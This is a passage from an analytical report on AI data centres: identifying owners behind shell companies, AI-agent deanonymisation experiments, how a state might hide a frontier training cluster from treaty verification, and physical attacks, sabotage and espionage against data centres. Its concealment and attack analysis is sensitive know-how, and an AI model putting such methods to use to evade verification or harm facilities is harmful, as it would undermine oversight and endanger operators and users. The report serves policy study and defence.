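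Hunterbrook also looked into the person who had signed J5's registrations, who works for a firm that sets up companies. That person was an officer of 78 businesses in the OpenCorporates database. Six had links to data centres, and four of those were confirmed Meta companies. The other two were J5 and Hatchbo LLC. Hatchbo had agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment for ten years, according to the supplier's stock-market filing.

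All four known cases involve Meta, but that is a small sample. Even if only half of this person's data centre clients belonged to Meta, the chance of that result would be 1 in 16. The headquarters address makes the evidence linking J5 to Meta much stronger. Hatchbo has no such address, and Hunterbrook is right to say that Meta's involvement there is unconfirmed.

Cleanview needed three people for most of a summer to build its first list, but AI tools are making such work cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers tested AI agents, programs that can search the web and reason over several steps. They used a language model to remove identifying details from the online profiles of people whose identities they knew, then asked the agents to work out who the people were. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

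*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example of how an agent can identify someone from their posts. A user posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details covered and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, they praise the food near campus, and the platform displays their city. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and universities, so an agent can look for a first author at a university in that city. An agent could combine a technician's posts about a new job, a long drive and a noisy building in much the same way.

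These experiments concerned people, and the evidence for data centres is less direct. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find and search permit databases, but its researchers still do some of the work by hand. Kadoa's *US Datacenter Construction Tracker* lists 2,241 US sites from building permits and public facility records, and is updated daily. However, it treats "Amazon / AWS", with 73 sites, and "Amazon Web Services", with seven, as separate operators, and lists only four sites for Google. Permits have become easy to collect, but connecting the names on them to the real owners still seems to take some investigation.

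### Who should be told, and when?

Residents want to know how a site will affect their electricity bills, water and noise levels. In Boyce, Louisiana, where Applied Digital negotiated a 300-acre project under NDAs, a local beekeeper told Michigan Public that he was worried about his bills and the environment, and asked why there was so little information. Saxena notes that officials may already have negotiated a project's tax breaks by the time the public hears of it. Sometimes even elected officials are left out. Matt Heinz, a Pima County supervisor, objected to being bound by an NDA he had neither signed nor known about.

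Developers want secrecy mostly for commercial reasons. Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition says that a company does not want competitors to learn where it is going or how fast. According to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), secrecy can also bring cheaper land and larger subsidies, and it lets a developer play one town off against another. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that NDAs make companies more willing to share information with officials. But West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, won a data centre without signing any.

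Security is a better reason for withholding floor plans than for withholding a site's total use of power or water. An intruder cannot use those totals to work out which room matters, and they are what residents most need to know. The commercial reasons for secrecy also weaken once the developer has bought the land and announced the project. Google had done both in Botetourt County, Virginia, yet the local water authority still blacked out the amount of water it had agreed to supply. The Roanoke Rambler, a local news outlet, sued, and a circuit court judge repeatedly ruled in its favour, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The authority's director said that in earlier deals confidentiality had almost always ended when the project was announced.

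Both sides agree that the public should be told about a project, but they differ on when. Braun accepts that people should hear of it once it is ready for elected officials to consider, while Prescott Balch, who advises residents opposing data centres in Wisconsin, wants the news to come well before that. Pima County's NDAs now expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose all the details, according to the AI Now Institute. In Wisconsin, state representative Clint Moses plans to introduce a complete ban on data centre NDAs in January 2027, and says he will extend it to the state's development agency.

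## Could a state hide a cluster large enough to train frontier AI?

Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Such limits fail if one signatory can train models on an undeclared cluster while the others comply. The proposals focus on computing power because frontier training needs so much of it. The amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board.

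*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about undeclared data centres. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, they expect monitoring of known chips and tracking of new ones to remain workable, but searches for hidden chips to fail.

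Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^27 operations in just under five months, and 100 perform 10^24 in the same time. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s, so a state might need far fewer than 100,000 chips to break a treaty.

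### What searchers can find at each size

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. The power figures are for H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Operations in five months | Satellite images | Electricity records | Informants and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^27 | Cooling plant on an industrial scale | 100–150 MW, a load few customers have | Effective |
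| 10,000 | 10^26 | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 10–15 MW, like a factory or a large hospital campus | Effective |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 1–1.5 MW, like a cold-storage warehouse | Partly effective |
| 100 | 10^24 | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 100–150 kW, like millions of businesses | Partly effective |

Smaller clusters are hard to identify from satellite images because they can use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings. The type of unit that cools a 100-chip container is also found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side, which helps with some doubtful cases at 1,000 chips, but the photographs show only the outside.

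Searchers also have more places to check when the cluster is smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Those figures leave out other buildings that look similar from above or use as much electricity.

Informants and documents can help expose a hidden site of any size, but a small site employs fewer people and buys less equipment, so it leaves fewer records.

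Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can find most unconcealed sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They admit that this threshold is based only on Clymer's classifier, so smaller sites may also be detectable.

### What electricity records add

An AI cluster training a model runs day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less power when they are empty. Someone with a utility's records can therefore look for customers whose consumption is high and almost constant.

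Many other customers fit that description, including aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and telephone exchanges. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to rule out. The US government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average mine's 75 MW would run nearly 50,000 H100s. Investigators can use the records to list suspect sites, but they still have to find out what is inside each building.

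Outsiders can see the utility's records only if the utility cooperates, and a government hiding a cluster is unlikely to order it to. A site with its own generators would not appear in those records. Scher and Thiergart write that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to hidden clusters, though not easily.

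Electricity records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse may use far more power than a warehouse should, and a site with no electricity account may have a row of turbines outside.

Other signals are less useful for finding a hidden cluster. The heaviest data traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the site, so an agency that monitors outside connections sees little of it. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even from underground, but only at close range. They can help investigators confirm a suspicion about one site but not search a whole country.

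### When the state is trying to hide it

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked to conceal it. They expect concealment to be difficult at 100,000, where satellites would still be partly effective, but they expect satellites to fail at 10,000.

These judgements come from reasoning about each method, not from trials in which one team hid a cluster and another looked for it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe concealment as under-investigated and the uncertainty as large. Their conclusion is still plausible, because the main clue to a cluster of 10,000 chips is its cooling equipment, which would not look out of place at a large factory.

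### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so a treaty that opened every medium-sized site to inspectors would mostly expose machines unrelated to AI. Some of those machines run governments' classified networks, and states would resist letting foreigners in.

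Chips are also easier to count. Fewer than 20 factories produce them, and one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips from manufacture until their owners destroy them, and the signed location replies described earlier could support those checks. If this worked, states would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach a hidden cluster afterwards.

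The difficulty is the chips that already exist. Epoch AI has not yet traced 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named owner, though it attributes 1.12 million of these to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the untraced chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, at ten times the size of the largest cluster in the table. Most of the missing chips may be in ordinary use at companies that Epoch AI has not identified, but a state would need only a tenth of them to build a cluster of 100,000.

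Estimates for China show how uncertain a national count can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the national total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The difference between the ends of that range is 3 million, enough for 30 clusters of 100,000 each.

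If China joined a treaty, it could declare its smuggled chips, but a foreign inspector would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against. Counting chips would work well for chips made after an agreement, but much less well for chips smuggled before it.

### Could the cluster be underwater or underground?

Some researchers worry that a state could put a cluster on the seabed, where ordinary satellite cameras cannot see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines how a state might do this with a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

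Existing underwater data centres are tiny compared with a cluster for training frontier AI. Microsoft's Project Natick kept a steel capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and it used 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander has two commercial capsules off Hainan, each with about 400 servers. Teague and colleagues estimate that the cluster they studied would need 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than any independently verified capsule has used, it would fill 75 to 100 capsules and cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares of seabed.

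Power and cooling would be manageable. Undersea cables already carry a gigawatt or more, and seawater removes heat without chillers or cooling towers.

That heat would warm the sea, and Teague and colleagues calculated whether a satellite could notice. The warming depends on how much water flows past to carry the heat away:

warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

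They took a case that favours the searcher, with 200 MW of heat, a cluster only 100 metres wide and mixing limited to the top 10 metres. Seawater needs about 4 million joules to warm one cubic metre by 1 °C. Sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the steadier ocean basins, so they set the warming at 0.3 °C and solved for the current:

200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

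A current faster than about 0.6 km per hour would keep a cluster's warming of the surface water below natural variation, and coastal currents are usually well above that speed. In a lake or sheltered inlet, where water might move at 0.018 km per hour, a 150 MW cluster would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which satellites could detect.

The calculation may somewhat underestimate how easily a cluster could be detected in open water. Natural temperature variations come and go while the cluster stays in one place, so an analyst who averaged many cloudless images might detect a smaller temperature difference. However, tides would blur that difference, and satellites that measure sea temperature accurately have coarse pixels.

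The cluster's sound would travel farther than its heat. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place the microphone inside them without permission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so the navy would need to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source, and the host could detect it.

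Construction is easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables that such a cluster needs. These ships broadcast their position by transponder, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. The capsules would probably come from the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. But monitors would miss a cable that a state had laid before the treaty, or one that looked like an ordinary commercial project.

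The greatest obstacle is maintenance. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half-hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, or by cleaning a cable, which nobody can do in a sealed capsule.

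Natick's servers failed at an eighth of the rate of servers on land, which Microsoft attributed partly to the dry nitrogen inside the capsule. But nitrogen does not prevent faults in the optical links between machines. A state would have to install many spare links or keep sending ships to lift the capsules, and satellites could see the ships.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could build such a cluster underwater, but that hiding one on land would be easier. Technicians can walk into an underground site in a mine or an excavated chamber, and the digging can resemble civil engineering or mining. Using an ordinary-looking industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract little attention. Both kinds of site may be easier to find than an underwater cluster once they are running, but their construction is harder to recognise. Treaty monitors therefore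 have more reason to worry about factories and mines than about underwater sites.

### How optimistic is AI 2040?

The most detailed public estimate of how much a state could hide is a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to locate the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. This lets them delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

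Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the supplement's main findings that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so his account is sympathetic. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast on the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare.

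The supplement also estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% confidence interval assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. These figures come from passages that readers quoted in a discussion of the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*.

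These percentages sound small because the world has far more chips by then in the scenario, about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The median hidden project would still be 15 times as large as the cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to conceal. The supplement's optimism therefore depends on the claim that a hidden project would fall too far behind the declared ones to matter, not on everything being found.

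That claim depends on how fast algorithms improve and who learns of the improvements. One of the scenario's creators argues in the same discussion that algorithms spread to secret projects but chips do not. So the plan lets declared computing grow, which makes hidden clusters less important, while it holds back research on algorithms. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in the post, objects that this would pile up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that governments could turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed.

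The team acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says many of its members had different intuitions while writing. It also thinks further work could improve the estimate considerably.

Other critics doubt that counting chips would be enough. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict publication. Another replies that if the American and Chinese governments both had such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. A third thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, a small hidden project would struggle to discover the algorithm itself, but it could still use one that others had published.

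### The people who know

Even a cluster that satellites miss needs people to build and run it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many builders, technicians and suppliers.

Baker and colleagues therefore give more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work than to satellite images. They consider the images a supplement because a determined state could evade them. If each person who knew of a project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 40% with 50 people and 94% with 287.

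A state would try to reduce those chances by choosing loyal staff, watching them and telling each one as little as possible. Staff under the same surveillance also do not decide independently whether to report, so a larger staff raises the chance of detection by less than the calculation implies. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this reason.

A treaty could make reporting easier. Baker and colleagues propose that employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements, and that they regularly meet inspectors in person. Inspectors could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. They could also interview staff, who may find it hard to keep a shared lie consistent. Limiting the questions to agreed subjects could protect trade and military secrets. All this requires the state's cooperation, and a state is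 unlikely to offer the staff of a hidden site for interviews. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking people with the relevant skills, which might show that researchers had disappeared from known laboratories, but they warn that this would raise privacy and sovereignty concerns.

Inspectors can confirm suspicions raised by the other methods, but they need to know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. If the evidence about an AI site is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and if necessary demand that the state pause some of its computing. A state could refuse, but under nuclear agreements other states may presume that a state that refuses is hiding a violation.

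AI itself may weaken these methods, because a secret project will need fewer people as models take over more engineering and research. In the example, the chance of a report falls to 18% with 20 people instead of 287. Builders and maintenance crews would be harder to replace, so the people most likely to expose a future project may know little about AI.

### Smaller clusters and better algorithms

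The table treats each cluster as a single site, but a state could use distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model together and exchange updates over a network. Google trained early Gemini models across several data centres, and researchers have since reduced how often the sites need to communicate.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of splitting a cluster of 100,000 H100s into 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use and less than the 10 MW at which satellite detection has worked. They have not shown that training across these sites would succeed at this scale, but they suppose it might cost 30% more than training at one site, an increase a state could afford.

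Splitting the cluster also gives searchers more chances. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, searchers would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of 20. The state would need crews, power and a cover story for every location. Baker and colleagues expect distributed training to weaken searches for suspect sites more than whistleblowing or chip tracking, because a distributed cluster involves as many chips and probably more people.

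More efficient chips reduce the power that a hidden cluster needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, chips equal to 100,000 H100s would need only a tenth as much power after five years. A treaty that cut off the supply of new chips would prevent a hidden cluster from benefiting from these improvements, but if states waited five years to sign it, they would have to search for much smaller sites.

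Better algorithms are harder to contain, because they can make old chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a task that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Treaty limits would have to fall at the same pace to cover the same ability, and would soon apply to clusters so small that searchers would find few of them. Alexander accepts that verification becomes impossible once a dangerous AI can be trained on the kind of hardware a university owns.

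Baker and colleagues also doubt that states could prevent violations indefinitely. They propose using verification to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable AI with fewer chips.

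## What can an adversary do once it knows the address?

Knowing the address is enough for some attacks and only a first step for others. The table sorts six kinds of action by what they require and what they harm. It omits breaking in over the internet, which doesn't require a street address.

| Action | Is the address enough? | What else the adversary needs | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military attack | Yes | Weapons that can reach the site | Loss of service, and of data with no copy elsewhere |
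| Sabotage | Almost | Someone on the spot who knows which equipment matters | Loss of service |
| Spying from nearby | No | A position close to the right equipment, and special receivers | Theft of information |
| Planting or altering equipment | No | Access to the building or to a supplier | Theft, or sabotage later |
| Pressure on staff | No | Names, and a hold over someone with access | Theft or sabotage |
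| Legal seizure | Only in the police's own country | A court order or similar power | Loss of service and of confidentiality |

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first such attack on public cloud infrastructure.

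AWS first said only that "objects" had struck one availability zone at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time and caused a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. That was 4.30 p.m. in the UAE, but RUSI places the strikes before sunrise. Late on 2 March, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports.

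Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf damaged the buildings and disrupted their power. Firefighters then shut off the mains supply and the generators, and the water used to suppress the fires did more damage. AWS's UAE region lost two of its three availability zones, and one zone in Bahrain had a long power cut. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

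Customers of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank could not use its app or reach its contact centre. The outage also hit the ride-hailing company Careem, the food delivery service Talabat and the trading app Sarwa, which recovered by moving to AWS sites elsewhere in the world. The business news outlet EnterpriseAM moved its website the same way and restored missing data by hand from its office systems.

Cloud customers who want protection against failures normally spread their work across zones. AWS keeps the zones in a region within 100 km of each other so data can pass between them quickly. That separation protects against a fire or a power cut, but one country's drones can easily reach all the zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once defeated customers' standard recovery plans.

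The plans rely on zones failing independently. If each of three zones had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of losing at least two in the same year would be about 0.03%, or less than once every 3,000 years. An attacker who knows all three addresses can make the zones fail together, so that estimate can't be relied on in a war.

### Why Iran chose them

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment, and outsiders do not know whether the strikes affected any military computing.

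RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew either. It suggests Iran may also have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and to disrupt ordinary people's lives. For both aims, Iran would need only the address of an American company's building.

The tenant's identity matters more in law. An attacker may target a data centre only if it serves an army and the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where each client's work runs, and the work can move between sites, so an attacker can't reliably judge whether a site meets either condition. RUSI doubts that even confirmed military use would have justified these strikes.

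According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a strike on 11 March disrupted pay for Iran's army and its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) by hitting a Tehran data centre, linked to Bank Sepah, that held their salary records. If the attacker chose the site for those records, it must have known the tenant as well as the address.

### A recovery that did not come

AWS reported progress on repairs within days, but on 30 April it said restoring the UAE region would take several months. Its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). AWS had also suspended billing in both regions, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

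On 2 April the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud computing centre in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations of Iranians, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). AWS lost a second Bahrain zone that month, and its whole region there went offline. In July the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. Bahraini, American and Amazon officials had not responded to that claim when Kamiar (2026) wrote *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

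On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS had not fully restored either its Bahrain or its UAE region. It said it could not restore data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, a loss that Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) describes as permanent. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

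Most customers avoided the worst because AWS had urged them to leave, and that advice probably saved more data than the repairs did. AWS began recommending a move after the first Bahrain zone was damaged in March, and most customers had gone before the second failed in April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

Oracle's customers have changed their plans too. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, says clients in the region now ask about a "digital embassy", which lets them move their computing to another country while keeping it under their own country's control. He told The National that banks and some other clients would need regulators' approval (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

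The UAE is considering whether to spread a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country instead of building it in one place. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply.

### Could secrecy have protected the Gulf sites?

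A data centre's location probably cannot be kept secret for long. WikiLeaks' list of Amazon data centres was too old to include these regions, but a data centre does not move, so a state can take its time finding it with satellite images, commercial directories and local informants. RUSI adds that the drones were well able to hit a target as large as a data centre.

Iran has since tried to show how much it knows. On 11 March a news outlet linked to the IRGC published a list of 29 "tech targets" in four countries, all belonging to American companies. In April an IRGC officer released a video that switched from a blurred satellite view of OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi to sharp night-time footage. Its caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*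 (2026). The campus was not a secret, so the video is better evidence of a threat than of an ability to find hidden sites.

Hiding the owner might have helped more than hiding the building. Iran was choosing American companies as targets, and a rented hall in a local landlord's name would have been harder to put on its list. Oracle now seems to see some value in secrecy. Watters said the company was reluctant to reveal the locations of all its Gulf sites. "We don't want any bad actors to somehow figure it out," he said.

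### The Gladstone study

An adversary whose saboteurs can reach a site may not need to attack it from the air. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data centre executives. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence personnel to judge how well it would withstand a hostile state.

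Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, report that the visitors quickly identified a way to put a $2 billion site out of action for $20,000 to $30,000. When the brothers asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Many essential parts are on back-order for years, and some come mostly or entirely from Chinese factories. China could delay replacements to slow an American project.

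The published version leaves out the method, the equipment and several of the recommendations. Harris and Harris randomised the length of the blacked-out passages so that readers could not guess the missing words. They say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive forms of the attack.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The cost estimate comes from people who had carried out similar operations elsewhere, one of whom assumed the attacker already had all the parts. The repair time is one manager's estimate. Nobody tested the attack, and the redactions prevent other experts from checking it. The Gulf strikes support the idea that a damaged data centre can stay offline for more than six months, but Iran used military drones and struck several sites, so the strikes are weak evidence of what a lone saboteur could do for $30,000.

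The study also claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. Some of its evidence is public, such as the case of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but much of it comes from unnamed insiders. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two incidents that the brothers said they had heard about. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a big American company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers unsuccessfully targeted a component whose loss would have shut a similar site for months. The companies and dates are not public.

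OpenAI responded that the study's claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more sympathetic, pointing out that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. His argument supports the study's general warning about espionage, but not its claim about the price of sabotage. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that critics had called the interviews behind the firm's previous report, from 2024, unscientific. The same doubt applies here, because people who agree to discuss security failures may not be typical.

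### A spy next door

An adversary can rent space in a colocation facility and receive a pass, so it may not have to break in. Shah and Feldman write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American AI company's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company that must obey China's intelligence laws.

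The landlord relies on keycards, cameras and entry logs to keep tenants apart. But technicians constantly replace servers, and many are local contractors on short jobs. Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician who is there regularly could get around these safeguards and leave a listening device nearby, or swap an ordinary component for one that sends information out. Tenants may also share cooling and management systems, and flaws in these or in shared chips and software sometimes let one customer see another's work.

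The spy still has to know which building to rent in. Landlords rarely disclose who their tenants are, which makes an AI company harder to find but also prevents it from learning who its neighbours are. Space is also scarce, so companies take whatever they can get and have less choice about whom they share a building with. Shah and Feldman advise companies with frontier AI to find out who else is in the building before they sign a lease.

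Governments have done little to help. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who was training AI models on their servers. A January 2025 rule would have kept model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Both measures have effectively been abandoned. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a plan to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres. American regulators would in any case have little power over shared buildings in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.

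Shah and Feldman give no example of a tenant stealing a model this way. The largest training clusters also fill whole buildings, so they have no other tenants. The risk is greater for smaller clusters and for the many sites where companies run finished models. Larger firms can face it too. xAI, for example, shares a building in Atlanta.

### Suppliers, staff and the courts

An adversary can also alter equipment before it reaches the site. To do this, it needs to know what the operator has ordered and from whom, so a supplier's order records are more useful to it than the site's location. Harris and Harris doubt that inspecting deliveries would stop a state that controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining to installation, which no AI company comes close to doing.

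To spy on a data centre from outside, an adversary must get close enough to pick up emanations, the unintended signals that equipment gives off. A data centre can also be used to spy on sites nearby. In 2024 US officials closed a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming because they feared that China would use it for surveillance.

Staff are easier to approach once an adversary knows where they work. It can search networking sites for people who list the town and a relevant job, then look for debts or grievances it can exploit, or relatives it can threaten. Harris and Harris write that China uses family and financial ties to recruit sources. The address helps the adversary identify staff, but it still has to find someone with the right access who will give in.

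Police who know the address still need legal authority to enter, and the host country's help if the site is abroad, as with the Silk Road server. A government may be able to get the data without entering the site or knowing where it is, by ordering a company under its jurisdiction to hand the data over. American and Chinese laws can both apply to data that the two countries' companies hold abroad.

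### Destruction and theft

CSIS observes that data, unlike data centres, can be moved. A customer can therefore survive the loss of a building, as EnterpriseAM did, if it already has a copy in another country and the attacker cannot reach it. Some customers in Bahrain had no such copy, because they lacked the time and permission they needed or had not acted, and AWS could do nothing for them afterwards.

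Stolen model weights are a different kind of loss because the developer still has its own files and may not notice the theft. The thief now has a working model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create, and deleting the original or moving to a new building does not take that copy back. The developer can't replace stolen weights in minutes as it could a stolen password, and can only make them less valuable by training a better model.

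IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, points out that the weights of a frontier model are harder to smuggle out than an idea, because they take up terabytes, which nobody can memorise or pass on in conversation. This helps the defender most against a distant hacker, since a person inside the building could carry several terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

Extra copies of a model's weights protect against destruction but make theft easier. Suppose an adversary has an independent 10% chance of succeeding at each site it attacks. If the weights are at only one site, it has a 10% chance of destroying them, or of stealing them if that is its aim. If there are copies at three sites and it attacks them all, it has a 0.1% chance of destroying every copy but a 27% chance of stealing at least one. A company that serves a model to users around the world has to put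 the weights in every data centre that runs it, so their secrecy may depend on the least secure one.

An adversary might also want to both steal a lab's work and sabotage it. Security professionals told Harris and Harris it was a very real possibility that China would wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence and copy what it needed. China would then quietly sabotage the lab's further work while Chinese companies finished developing superintelligence themselves.

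## How much protection does a secret address give?

An attacker may need little more than an address to destroy a data centre, so operators have good reason to keep the address secret. Security engineers distrust protection that relies on secrecy, for reasons that go back to an argument about military codes.

### Kerckhoffs's principle applied to places

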